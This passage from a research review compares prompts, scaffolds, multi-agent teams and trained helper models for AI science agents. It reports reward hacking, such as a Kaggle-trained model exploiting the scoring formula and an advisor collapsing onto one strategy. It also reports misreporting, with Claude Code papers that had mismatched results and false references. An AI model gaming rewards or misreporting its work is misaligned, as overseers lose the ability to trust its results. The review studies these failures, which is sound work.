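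Some judges are harder to please than others, so Fulcrum rescales the average score S as

(S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀),

where S₀ is the score with no guidance and S₁ is the score when the prompt writer can see the rubric. A result of 0 therefore means that the optimiser learned nothing useful, and 1 means that it did as well as if it had read the rubric.

In follow-up experiments the same month, the researchers looked for ways to raise this score, with Claude Opus 4.6 as both optimiser and judge and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the poet. They divided the agent's performance into efficiency (the improvement it gets from each label) and propensity (how much of the budget it uses before it stops). An agent that stops after 3,000 of its 10,000 labels could do better by learning more from each label or by carrying on. Propensity was a problem because agents with larger budgets used more labels but a smaller share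 of their budget.

The researchers improved efficiency by adding a note to the prompt that the task was learnable, that a score of about 9 on the judge's scale was possible, and that an agent scoring around 4 was far from the best result. With GPT-5.5 as the optimiser and 1,000 labels, this note alone raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412. For Opus, they usually combined it with general advice on testing hypotheses. The combined prompt improved results across budgets without making the agent use more labels, although with 10,000 labels the agent used about 1.3 times as many tokens. Researchers seldom have the information in the note, because nobody can promise an agent that an open problem has a near-perfect answer.

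To change propensity, the researchers altered the scaffold in four ways.

| Scaffold | What it did | Result with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Work-harder loop | Saved each final submission and told the agent to keep improving it | In 13 of 15 runs the agent declared that it had run out of improvements and stopped using labels |
| Submission gate | Held back the final test until the agent had used 95% of its labels | Agents used up labels by testing old prompts on large batches |
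| Handoff | Replaced the agent at each submission with a fresh one, which received a summary, the saved prompt and all the files | Among the highest scores |
| Compaction | Condensed the agent's history every 40,000 tokens | Among the highest scores |

Forcing the agent to continue either wasted labels or failed to get it to use them. Runs in the work-harder loop ended with an average of more than half their budget left. Handoff and compaction gave the agent a shorter history to work from, and it then continued without being forced. Together, the added prompt and handoff roughly doubled the score at every label budget and improved results with each of the five judges.

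Persistence does not fully explain why fresh starts help. Agents given a budget of 1,000 labels already used nearly all of them. The researchers therefore told an agent that it had 200 labels, replaced it with a new agent when it submitted, and repeated this until all 1,000 were gone. Scores still rose, and the agents used about 2.4 times as many tokens. Fresh starts seem to have made the agents think more about each result. The extra tokens also made each run more expensive, which a comparison at equal label budgets does not show.

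The researchers also tried a manager agent that divided the budget among sub-agents and read their results. It did not help, and neither did a long instruction to try very hard. They did not develop either idea far, so the result is weak evidence against manager agents.

These results all come from writing poems to a judge's taste. They are evidence about how agents search when feedback is noisy and limited, but the gains may not carry over to scientific work, where experiments are slower and the agent may not know how good a result it could get.

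### A team without a manager

Machine-learning research is closer to science and also involves repeated tests with noisy results. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) gave such work to nine agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, with no central planner. Each agent repeatedly starts a new session, reads a shared record, does one job, writes down the result and exits. The record contains the best program so far, a log of every experiment, a list of dead ends and a discussion forum.

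The agents begin by proposing research directions on the forum and dividing themselves into teams. Three analysts then propose experiments, and six experiment agents carry them out by changing the best program and running it. A program's score varies a little from run to run, so a small improvement may be luck. The system accepts an improvement at once if it is larger than two standard deviations of that variation, and accepts a smaller one only if a second run also beats the old program. When a team stops making progress, the agents reopen the discussion and may form new teams.

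The main baseline was Autoresearch, a single agent that uses the same model and tries one change after another. On BioML-Bench, a set of 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the team and the single agent each had 4 hours per task on an H100 graphics processor to run experiments, or 16 hours for medical imaging. On average, the team placed at the 74.4th percentile of the human leaderboards and the single agent at the 66.1st.

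The team and the single agent had equal computing time, but over the 24 tasks the team's model calls cost $3,985 and the single agent's cost $910. The team was designed to get more from each experiment, not to save tokens, which is reasonable when experiments are the main expense. But the result cannot show how a single agent would have done with the same money. Tests that give single agents and teams equal token budgets address a different question from this comparison.

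The averages also make the team's lead look more solid than it is. The team scored higher than the single agent on 15 of the 24 tasks and lower on the other nine. Nearly all of its net lead in percentiles came from three drug-discovery tasks. On one of them, predicting which molecules can enter the brain, scoring 0.920 instead of 0.909 moved the team from the 25th percentile to the 75th. Gao and colleagues checked for luck by repeating only one task, the prediction of which molecules block the potassium channel hERG. The team beat the single agent's score in all three runs.

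Another test was to improve a small language model's training program through five-minute experiments. Scores were in bits per byte, which is lower when the model predicts text better, and the original program scored 0.998. The team reached about 0.978 after 34 experiments, while Autoresearch, the single agent, needed 65. But Autoresearch caught up, and the two effectively tied at 0.9773 after its 83 experiments and 0.9777 after the team's 71, since identical programs differ by about 0.001 between runs.

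The team did better than the single agent when improvements became hard to find, which is the study's strongest evidence for using a team. Both systems restarted from the team's best program, with the same list of dead ends. The team accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while the single agent found no improvement in 100. One of the seven changes only remeasured the starting program, and each system ran only once, but the gap is nearly five times the usual variation.

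The shared record probably contributed much of the benefit. When Gao and colleagues ran six agents that could not see each other's work, five discovered the same improvement in their first two experiments, and the group spent about a third of its budget on duplicate work. Larger teams were not reliably better. Two agents matched the score of nine on the language-model task. On the task of predicting how mutations affect the binding of the coronavirus spike protein, two agents scored 0.874, nine scored 0.670 and fourteen scored 0.506. Nine agents did best on the hERG task.

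The team of agents also developed a new method for predicting the effects of protein mutations. The agents started from Kermut, the best existing program for this task, and worked on data from a single laboratory assay. Gao and colleagues then froze the new method and applied it to all 217 assays in the ProteinGym benchmark. The average rank correlation between predictions and measurements rose from 0.657 to 0.700. A single answer could not have supplied this method, because the agents had to build and test many versions to find out which worked. The comparison did not include an agent working alone, so it supports repeated experiments but leaves open whether the work needed a team.

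## The case for training a small model

A scaffold gives a model tools and further attempts, but the model still has to choose how to use them. The 8B model that repeated one stress calculation for 50 rounds in SciAgentGym had tools to choose from but couldn't judge when to stop. Experienced researchers can often tell when to abandon an approach or which check is worth an hour of computing, but they find this judgement hard to put into words. A short rule such as "stop if the method isn't working" doesn't help much if the model can't tell whether the method is working. Rules for every situation would make a very long prompt, most of it irrelevant to any given task. Advocates of training therefore want a model to learn this judgement from the results of many attempts and store it in its weights.

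Asawa and colleagues say that a model's weights can hold far more information than a prompt. Researchers usually train a small model, either to do the scientific work or to help a stronger model do it.

### How GRPO and LoRA work

GRPO compares the rollouts in a group by giving each one an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (s + ε)

Here Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, R̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

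Suppose a model tries four times to replicate a figure, and a judge gives the attempts 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training then makes every token in the fourth attempt more likely and the tokens in the other three less likely, with the largest reduction for the first. All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so training also makes sensible steps in a poor attempt less likely. GRPO relies on many attempts to correct this, since sensible steps should appear more often in good attempts than in bad ones.

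Because GRPO divides by s, rewards of 0.37, 0.39, 0.39 and 0.45 would produce the same four advantages, although the attempts are almost equally good. If the judge is noisy, GRPO can push the model as hard towards a lucky attempt as towards one that was clearly better than the rest.

Training with LoRA takes fewer computing resources because, for each large weight matrix, it trains only two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 64, LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

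### A small model that does the work

*SciResearcher* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer hard questions in biology and chemistry by searching the scientific literature. The scaffold stayed the same, with a main agent that plans and two sub-agents that browse the web and read files. Training changed only the main agent's weights.

Few suitable training questions existed, so Zheng and colleagues built a system to write them. For a conceptual question, a web agent finds a paper on a scientific topic and writes a question about it. A second agent then replaces a key term in the question with a clue that requires another search. For a computational question, the system extracts a set of equations from a paper and invents a scenario that uses them. Language models then write five programs to solve the question. The system discards the question if the programs all agree,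 all fail in the same way or all disagree. Otherwise, it takes the majority answer after a language model does a further check. Some of these answers are probably wrong, and Zheng and colleagues did not have experts audit the questions on a large scale.

The final training set had only 727 tasks, about a third of them from existing datasets. Zheng and colleagues first trained Qwen to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's successful attempts at the tasks, then trained it using GRPO with a reward based on the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests. For the third, they trained a separate version without that test's questions.

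| Model in the same scaffold | HLE-Bio/Chem-Gold (149 expert questions) | SuperGPQA-Hard-Biology (92) | TRQA-Literature (172 on research into therapies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.05 | 22.83 | 34.88 |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation | 12.75 | 31.52 | 47.67 |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation and GRPO | 19.46 | 35.87 | 49.42 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 10.74 | 38.04 | 46.51 |

Training added 54 correct answers across the 413 questions. Imitating Claude accounted for 37 of them and GRPO for 17, so most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model's way of working. GRPO contributed more than imitation only on HLE, the hardest of the three tests.

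The trained agent also took more steps than the untrained one and called tools more often. GRPO then made it work longer on HLE and slightly less long on the two easier tests, while scores rose on all three. This is the study's best evidence that a model can learn when to keep going. The trained agent had mixed results as a substitute for a large model. Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools scored 18.79% on HLE, just below the trained agent, but 65.22% on the SuperGPQA questions, nearly twice the agent's score.

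In *ANAGENT For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a team of agents to write the passage of a paper that discusses a given table or figure. A planner divides the job, an expert looks up background information, a solver writes the passage and a critic asks for revisions. The agents learned first from passages in published papers, then through GRPO with a separate reward for each role.

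Guo and colleagues report relative gains of up to 13% from the untrained team and up to 42% with training, but the starting scores were low. The untrained team raised Qwen3-VL 8B from 27.4 to 31.1, and a 42% rise from a similar starting point would be about 11 points. The score averages six measures of how closely the text resembles the original passage, and half of them count shared wording. A model trained on published passages will write more like them, which can raise this score even if the analysis is no better. Similarly, adding a single example to the prompt raised the team's gain on shared wording from 15% to 28%, but its gain on similarity of meaning only from 8% to 10%.

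### Training on one problem at a time

Machine-learning competitions offer a more objective reward, because a script can score the result. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 12 tasks from the competition site Kaggle, using PPO, the older reinforcement learning method from which GRPO derives. The model writes a complete program that trains a predictor, and the predictor's score on the test data becomes the reward.

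Ordinary reinforcement learning pushed the model towards fast programs, even if slower ones scored better, because fast programs produce more updates in the same period. A one-minute program produces ten times as many as a ten-minute one. On one text-classification task, the model settled on a simple method that ran in less than a second. Yang and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each update by the program's running time, after which the model found slower and better solutions.

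The reward also had to separate near misses from complete failures. A program that failed outright received −10. A frozen copy of the small model inserted print statements to mark stages such as loading the data, and each one that appeared in the output added 0.1 to the score. The copy had to be frozen because a model that wrote its own print statements could earn the reward without doing the work.

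After training, the 3B model beat the untrained version on all 12 tasks, even though the untrained version used AIDE, a scaffold for this kind of work. It also scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AIDE on eight tasks and lower on three, and Claude produced no valid submission on the other. The average improvement over Claude was 22%. In a materials-science task about transparent conductors, the trained model's error was 0.059, compared with 0.083 for Claude and 0.178 for the untrained model.

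However, the small model had considerable advantages. Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy for each task, used the test score as the reward and reported the best of 128 final programs. They chose tasks on which the untrained model could already produce a valid program. Each task took one to three days on eight A100 graphics processors, whereas Claude had 24 hours. The result shows that a weak model can get very good at one problem through practice, but not that it became a better machine-learning engineer, because each copy was tested only on the task it had trained on.

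### A small model that gives advice

A small model trained as an advisor can leave the difficult scientific reasoning to a stronger, frozen model. Asawa and colleagues developed two versions of this design. In the two-step version, the advisor writes its advice before the frozen model answers. In the three-step version, the frozen model makes an attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the frozen model revises its answer. Commenting on an attempt is easier than giving advice from scratch, but the three-step version calls the frozen model twice as often.

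During training, the advisor writes several pieces of advice for each task, and GRPO compares the scores of the resulting answers. The method needs no examples of good advice, but the reward is noisy because the frozen model may make a mistake despite good advice. Asawa and colleagues considered averaging the scores of several answers for each piece of advice but found it too expensive.

They used the three-step version with a frozen GPT-4.1 mini for the tax problems, and the two-step version with a frozen GPT-4o mini to translate Kalamang, a language with very few written texts, into English. The translation score, chrF, measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation.

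| Arm | Tax problems (% correct) | Translation (chrF) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 64.8 | 33.1 |
| With an untrained advisor | 52.0 | 33.2 |
| GEPA | 58.4 | 33.0 |
| With a trained advisor | 76.8 | 45.8 |

GEPA was allowed as many reward evaluations as advisor training, which makes the comparison fairer than many. But Asawa and colleagues do not specify which prompt it optimised. They describe its tax score as an improvement over the untrained advisor, which suggests that GEPA optimised a prompt in the advisor system, starting from 52.0%. If so, the tax result is little evidence of what GEPA could have done with GPT-4.1 mini's own prompt, which started from 64.8%. The choice of prompt matters less for translation, where the frozen model scored almost the same with and without the untrained advisor, and GEPA did not improve on either score.

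The translation result is strong evidence that weights can hold things a searched prompt did not capture. What the advisor learned, though, was probably vocabulary and grammar more than judgement. A third experiment comes closer to judgement. An advisor guided Gemini 2.5 Flash through software repairs, with new advice after every five actions. The reward was 0 for a failed repair and

0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) / 40

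for a successful one, so a repair in ten steps earned 0.875. Gemini alone fixed 61.2% of the problems in an average of 19.1 steps. With an untrained advisor, it needed only 13.7 steps but fixed 52.6%. With a trained one, it fixed 61.2% in 14.4 steps. In one case, the untrained advisor had written a long plan with a guess at the solution, while the trained advisor recommended a single search command to find the relevant code.

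Researchers who can train the main model should probably do that rather than train a small model to advise it. Asawa and colleagues compared the two options on translation with Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 31.2 without help. A trained 3B advisor raised the score to 39.0, and training the 7B model directly raised it to 42.4. An advisor also helps only if its advice is useful to the main model. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a trained advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance.

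None of these tasks is scientific research. Faraday, the trained research director in the figure-replication study, is the closest scientific counterpart.

### Learning more from each attempt

GRPO trains an advisor on how well a whole attempt went, without identifying which piece of advice helped or harmed it. Two methods from autumn 2026 try to identify this.

*AdviSD* keeps GRPO and adds corrections to individual pieces of advice. After an imperfect attempt, another model reads the record and flags up to five points where the advice should have been different. Some of these corrections are useless because the frozen model would have done the same thing anyway. To filter them out, the method uses the advisor's own probabilities to calculate how likely the frozen model's recorded response was with and without the advice. It keeps a correction if the two differ by more than a threshold, or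 if the advisor had abstained. A copy of the advisor is then shown the feedback, and the advisor learns to match that copy's word choices without seeing the feedback itself.

The main test used Qwen3-8B as the small advisor on BFCL-v3, a set of tasks that require a series of tool calls. The scores are averages over three training runs or prompt searches.

| Arm | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
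|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Prompt found by GEPA | 59.4 | 58.0 |
| Untrained small advisor | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| Frozen model advised by a second copy of itself | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Small advisor trained with GRPO | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Small advisor trained with AdviSD | 67.8 | 63.1 |

In this study, the advisor trained with GRPO beat GEPA, which optimised the frozen model's own prompt, by only 2.0 and 0.9 points, much less than on the tax problems. GEPA also used fewer attempts, 8,192 compared with 12,800. Claude did better with advice from a second copy of itself than from the small advisor trained with GRPO. The large gains appeared only with the added corrections, and it mattered which corrections the advisor learned from. Training on the same number of randomly selected corrections gave scores of 62.9 with Gemini and 60.6 with Claude.

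*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) trains a small advisor by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. A strong model first studies the frozen agent's failures and uses them to compile a fixed list of strategies and specific instructions. The agent then tries every strategy on every training question. A teacher model, which can see the grades and the correct answers, selects the advice that would have helped most. The advisor learns to choose that advice from the question alone.

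Koyluoglu's main test used a financial research agent made by Samaya, where Koyluoglu works. An 8B advisor raised the agent's score on expert-written questions from 52.9% to 56.6%. The method also helped with a set of expert writing tasks. Half of these were scientific, such as extracting the steps of a materials synthesis or describing a protein. On 100 test documents, advice raised the share of required points that a frozen Qwen3-4B covered from 49.7% to 54.5%. Each result comes from a single run.

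One of Koyluoglu's controls weakens the argument for tailoring advice to each case. On the financial questions, the agent met 53.9% of the essential criteria without advice, 57.9% with a fixed instruction to take figures from the tables in company filings, and 59.9% with the trained advisor. On a separate validation set, it scored 69.1% with the fixed instruction and 69.2% with the advisor. Adding one sentence to the prompt could therefore provide most of the benefit, once the experiments had shown which sentence to use.

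### What training costs

Training requires many tasks with reliable grades, and each task needs many attempts. In an example from Asawa and colleagues, training on 200 tasks, with 20 passes through the data and eight pieces of advice per task on each pass, takes 32,000 calls to the frozen model. They estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they trained with cheaper ones. Imitation is also expensive. Koyluoglu's financial agent had to answer 1,819 questions under four strategies, at about a dollar and four minutes per answer. That comes to roughly $7,000, and 20 days if the agent produces the answers one at a time. Training the advisor took only a few hours on one graphics processor.

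Reinforcement learning can also raise the reward without improving the work. When Koyluoglu tried GRPO on the financial advisor, the reward measured how closely its advice matched the teacher's, with partial credit for a second-best strategy. The reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74, but the advisor had learned to recommend the same strategy for almost every question. A stricter reward fixed this, yet the agent still did worse than before GRPO. Before Yang and colleagues introduced partial credit, their model stopped using machine learning on a Kaggle task about the sentiment of tweets and instead wrote a program that used the scoring formula to pick phrases directly from the test input. The reward does not reveal such shortcuts, so developers have to look for them in the model's output.

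A trained helper also needs maintenance. It learns to correct the tendencies of one frozen model, which may change when the provider releases a new version. *AdviSD* advisors still helped when they advised a model from another company, but less than advisors trained for that model. If an advisor gives bad advice, the developer may have to change the training data or the reward and train it again, whereas a bad instruction in a prompt can simply be deleted. The helper also adds to the cost of every task. Samaya's agent cost $1.14 per question with the advisor and $0.93 without it, although the agent's own high-effort setting cost $1.81 and scored slightly lower than the advised agent.

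## The case that the base model matters most

Some researchers would rather put effort into improving the base model, the language model at the centre of the system, than into building and maintaining better prompts, scaffolds or helpers. The base model decides what to try, how to interpret a result and when to give up on an idea, and these researchers doubt that anything built around it can make up for bad decisions. The most detailed evidence for their view comes from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 25,000 attempts at scientific tasks in a test framework called Corral.

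### Eight domains, three models, two scaffolds

Four of Corral's eight domains have a known procedure that the agent must carry out correctly. It simulates molecules, builds surface models for the study of catalysts, trains a predictor of material properties or operates an atomic force microscope. In three others the agent has to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the metal ions in a solution or the layout of a resistor network. The eighth domain, planning how to make a molecule from ingredients that can be bought, falls in between. Most domains have several levels of difficulty. Ion identification starts with three to five common candidates and ends with 15 or more, some of which react alike. The agent has a limited sample, so it must avoid wasting tests.

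Ríos-García and colleagues ran each of the three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b) in two scaffolds. Both scaffolds run the same loop with the same tools and differ only in how the model expresses its actions. In ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and tool calls as one piece of text, and the program has to find the calls by their tags. In structured tool calling, the model makes its calls in a separate format that model providers build into their services. The researchers also varied verbosity, the amount of detail in the tool descriptions.

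The table shows average scores out of 100 for some of the tasks. The last row averages all 17 combinations of domain and difficulty.

| Task | Claude, ReAct | Claude, tool calling | GPT-4o, ReAct | GPT-4o, tool calling | gpt-oss, ReAct | gpt-oss, tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules from spectra (harder level) | 39 | 23 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Ion identification (easiest level) | 60 | 56 | 6 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
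| Resistor networks | 73 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 47 |
| Synthesis planning (easiest level) | 85 | 88 | 75 | 85 | 5 | 78 |
| Molecular simulation (easier level) | 53 | 80 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 60 |
| Surface construction | 100 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Average of all 17 | 53 | 49 | 22 | 20 | 4 | 32 |

Claude scored about 30 points higher than GPT-4o on average, and the gap was much larger on some of the tasks with something hidden. Changing the scaffold shifted either model's average by less than five points.

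### Estimating ability from exam questions

Ríos-García and colleagues wrote knowledge and reasoning exam questions for each domain to find out what made one model better than another. One knowledge question asks which of five oxides is white and insoluble in water. A reasoning question gives the results of two tests on an unknown black salt and asks what else must be true of it.

Some questions are harder than others, and some are better at separating strong models from weak ones. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, allows for both. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

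P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates abilities. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when a = 1 and 88% when a = 2. The method estimates all these numbers together from the pattern of right and wrong answers, and a right answer counts for more on a question with a large a.

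The strongest and weakest models were more than 5.3 standard units apart on reasoning about ions, but this gap is based on only 20 questions, of which Claude got 70% right and GPT-4o 30%.

The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts success on the main tasks from these abilities, the domain and difficulty, the scaffold and the verbosity. They divided the variance it explained as follows:

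| Source | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Reasoning ability | 41.4% |
| Domain and difficulty | 30.1% |
| Scaffold | 1.5% |
| Verbosity | 0.1% |

Differences between individual tasks account for most of the rest. A second calculation, which combines the model's knowledge and reasoning into one component, gives that component 45.2%. Seven other regressions used different assumptions. Across all eight, the model's share ranged from 31% to 46% and the scaffold's stayed below 4%, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of equation.

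It is safer to attribute the 41.4% to the model than to reasoning in particular. The chosen regression has a separate baseline, knowledge weight and reasoning weight for each combination of domain and difficulty. With three adjustable numbers for three models, it could fit almost any differences between them, whatever the cause.

### Ignored evidence and borrowed runs

The agents' records give more direct evidence about reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in a sample of ReAct runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and its labels agreed closely with those of human experts. The agent gathered some evidence and then ignored it in 68% of runs, and it revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%. In one run, Claude proposed that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum, which showed six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had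 three. Claude wrote that the molecule therefore wasn't an isopropyl ester, but submitted the isopropyl ester anyway.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that such habits belong to the base model and persist in any scaffold. But the analysis behind this conclusion included only ReAct runs, so it can't show whether the habits persist in other scaffolds. Experts also hand-labelled 773 runs from both the ReAct and tool-calling scaffolds. They marked 240 statements of a plan in Claude's ReAct runs and 34 in its tool-calling runs, though the total number of labels was similar. So the scaffold can change how a model works even when its average score hardly changes.

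The researchers also tried what they call an extreme form of scaffolding, in which they started new runs with part of an old run already in the agent's history. They included either the old run's first one or two steps or all but its last one or two. The program repeated the old tool calls in the live environment, so the agent continued from a real state. To get the old runs, the researchers ran each task 15 times and selected tasks that the agent solved between 20% and 80% of the time, which gave them both successful and failed runs.

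Giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run raised its success rate at training a predictor of material properties. In the spectra, ion and synthesis planning tasks, early steps did not help. Success rose only when the agent received a nearly complete successful run, which left little work to do. Nearly complete failed runs cut the success rate to 12% or less in the spectra and ion tasks.

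This is good evidence that a promising start is not enough for a model to succeed on hard problems. It is weaker evidence against scaffolds, because the first tests on an unknown solution may be similar in good and bad runs. A scaffold can also check the agent's work at every step, which the experiment did not try. The harm from failed runs even suggests that a scaffold could help by discarding a bad history, as the fresh starts in Fulcrum's poetry task did.

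### What a small share of variance means

Variance depends on squared differences, which makes a small effect look smaller still. Suppose an experiment runs two models in each of two scaffolds, with equal numbers of tasks. One model scores M points more than the other in both scaffolds, and one scaffold adds S points for both models. Each of the four scores then lies M/2 above or below the overall average because of the model, and S/2 above or below it because of the scaffold. The variance is M²/4 + S²/4, so the scaffold's share is

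S² / (S² + M²).

Suppose a scaffold adds 10 points to a model's score. If the models being compared are 60 points apart, the scaffold accounts for 10²/(10² + 60²), or about 3%, of the variance in scores. If they are 5 points apart, it accounts for 10²/(10² + 5²), or 80%, although its user gains the same 10 points.

In Corral, reasoning ability explains about 28 times as much of the variance as the scaffold does. Effect size scales with the square root of variance, so the typical scaffold effect was about a fifth as large as the typical effect of reasoning ability.

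The choice of models also made the scaffold's share small. The study's version of GPT-4o was more than a year older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a laboratory choosing between current leading models would usually face a smaller gap. The two scaffolds were also nearly the same. Ríos-García and colleagues did not test a team of agents, a separate planner, a program that summarises the history or a model trained for the tasks. They acknowledge that their scores measure only what minimal scaffolds achieve, so their conclusion that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning goes further than the experiment supports.

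Although these scaffolds are similar, gpt-oss-120b scored 0 on surface construction in ReAct and 100 with tool calling, probably because of formatting. About 41% of its runs contained malformed responses, such as a missing closing tag, which the program did not try to repair. The regression has no term for a scaffold that suits one model better than another, so it cannot represent a format that helps gpt-oss-120b greatly and slightly hurts the other two. The model accounts for 77% of the variance in the table's six averages, the scaffold for 5%, and particular combinations of the two for 18%. GPT-4o scores 18 points higher than gpt-oss-120b in ReAct but 12 points lower with tool calling.

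In other studies, the answer depends heavily on what the researchers compare. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tried the same two formats on 15 simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-4o solved ten tasks with tool calling and six with ReAct. The much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved eleven with tool calling, so changing the format mattered more than changing the model. The sample is tiny, but a more varied leaderboard for fixing software bugs also shows large differences between scaffolds. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) estimates separate effects for 10 scaffolds and 7 models on it. The best and worst scaffolds differ by 37.6 points, and the best and worst models by 47.9. Some teams worked harder than others or tuned a scaffold to a particular model, so these figures are not clean causal effects. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) divides up the variance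 on another leaderboard and repeats the calculation with parts of the data removed. The scaffold's share was among the estimates that changed most in relative terms.

### Plain agents against specialised ones

If the base model matters most, an elaborate scaffold should add little to a simple one, and several comparisons support this. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model is likely to fail at it. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did no better on this measure with Claude Code than with METR's own simpler scaffolds, and GPT-5 did no better with Codex. In *ResearchClawBench* (2026), a set of 40 tasks based on published papers, Claude Code scored 21.5 out of 100, the highest of seven research agents, while Claude Opus 4.7 in a lightweight harness scored 20.7.

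*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) identifies the model as the main bottleneck, although its results are more mixed. With the weaker MiniMax-M2.7, scores differed by only two points across harnesses. Replacing it with Claude Opus 4.7 added 11.5 points in a minimal harness but 6.1 in Claude Code. The choice of harness therefore mattered more with the stronger model, which scored higher in the minimal harness.

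One comparison involves complete research papers. FARS, made by the company Analemma, automates research using separate agents that produce ideas, plan, run experiments and write, with checks between the stages (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *FARS*). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, asked whether ordinary coding agents could do as well. In their set-up, ResearchArena, an agent receives short guidelines and a topic, such as computer vision or compiler optimisation, and does everything else itself. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 topics.

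An automated reviewer from Stanford then scored the papers from 0 to 10 without seeing any code. Zhang and colleagues also had the three agents review every ResearchArena paper with access to its code and results.

| Papers | Number | Score from text alone | Score with access to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 39 | 5.45 | 4.59 |
| FARS | 102 | 5.06 | Not tested |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 39 | 4.93 | 4.51 |
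| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 39 | 4.24 | 3.38 |
| Human papers accepted by a leading conference | 100 | 5.59 | Not tested |
| Human papers rejected by the same conference | 100 | 5.34 | Not tested |

Zhang and colleagues conclude on their project page that complex specialised frameworks are unnecessary. Plain Claude Code was also far cheaper. The ResearchArena papers cost about $9 each, while Tang and colleagues put FARS at about $1,120 per paper. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the one for FARS includes its graphics processors and the one for ResearchArena seems to be mainly agent subscriptions.

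But Zhang and colleagues scored papers that FARS had already produced and did not run FARS itself on Opus 4.6. The 0.39-point difference between Claude Code and FARS therefore combines any effects of the scaffold, the base model and the choice of topics. Under the same guidelines, Claude Code and Kimi Code were 1.21 points apart, which fits the view that models matter more. However, the two agents also had different harnesses, which could explain some or all of the gap.

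The reviewer is another weak point. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers of the same papers scored them 1.52 points apart. It also couldn't detect whether an experiment had taken place. When Zhang and colleagues checked Claude Code's papers by hand, 31% reported both results and experimental settings that did not match the files, and 36% contained false references. Codex scored lower than FARS on text alone, but only 5% of its papers had mismatches in both results and settings.

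Tang and colleagues say that human reviewers who could inspect FARS's code and logs reported integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers. The two studies used different standards, so they cannot show whether FARS's checks left its papers with fewer integrity problems than Claude Code's. A reviewer that reads only the text would probably miss any such difference.

### The scaffold builders' reply

Tang and colleagues agree that current models have bad habits. On long projects, models tend to attempt everything in one pass and to declare a task complete after a shallow attempt. To counter this, FARS turns each proposal into an ordered list of experiments and gives the agent one item at a time. A second agent reviews the plan for each item, and ordinary code checks that the outputs are complete. A similar check in Corral could have rejected the isopropyl ester, since the simulated and measured spectra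 visibly disagreed. Such checks work only when the developer knows in advance what to check.

Comparisons by a system's own builders can have the same flaw as ResearchArena. Using the Stanford reviewer, Tang and colleagues gave FARS an average score of 5.00 and The AI Scientist, an earlier system, 2.29. But The AI Scientist's papers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so better models may explain much of the improvement.

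CORE-Bench is a cleaner test because the same models ran in both scaffolds. Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78% but lowered the older Opus 4.1's from 51% to 42%. On average, switching to Claude Code added about 13 points, and so did switching to the newer model. The model and the scaffold each account for about 21% of the variance in these four scores. The remaining 58% comes from the interaction between them, because Claude Code helped one model and hurt the other.

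Scaffold builders can cite this result because anyone who had tried only the standard scaffold would have thought the newer model was worse. Defenders of the base model can answer that Claude Code helped only a model able to use it. The leaderboard's page on *Claude Code* also shows that Sonnet 4 scored 47% in that scaffold and Sonnet 4.5 scored 62%, so changing only the model added about 15 points.

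*ST-Bench* (2026) reports a large gain from scaffolding on scientific data analysis. On 492 held-out questions, a single GPT-5 agent scored 11.0 out of 100 and the best multi-agent workflow scored 32.0. Nearly all of the improvement came from reaching a usable result more often. Among runs that reached one, the strongest workflows met their scientific targets about as often as the single agent did.

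## Can prompts or scaffolds match training? Studies that tried both

Most studies of prompts and scaffolds don't test training, and many studies of training compare the trained model only with a plain prompt. The figure-replication study by Falck and colleagues is unusual because it uses the same scientific tasks to test prompt search, a scaffold and training, with GPT-5.5 writing the code each time.

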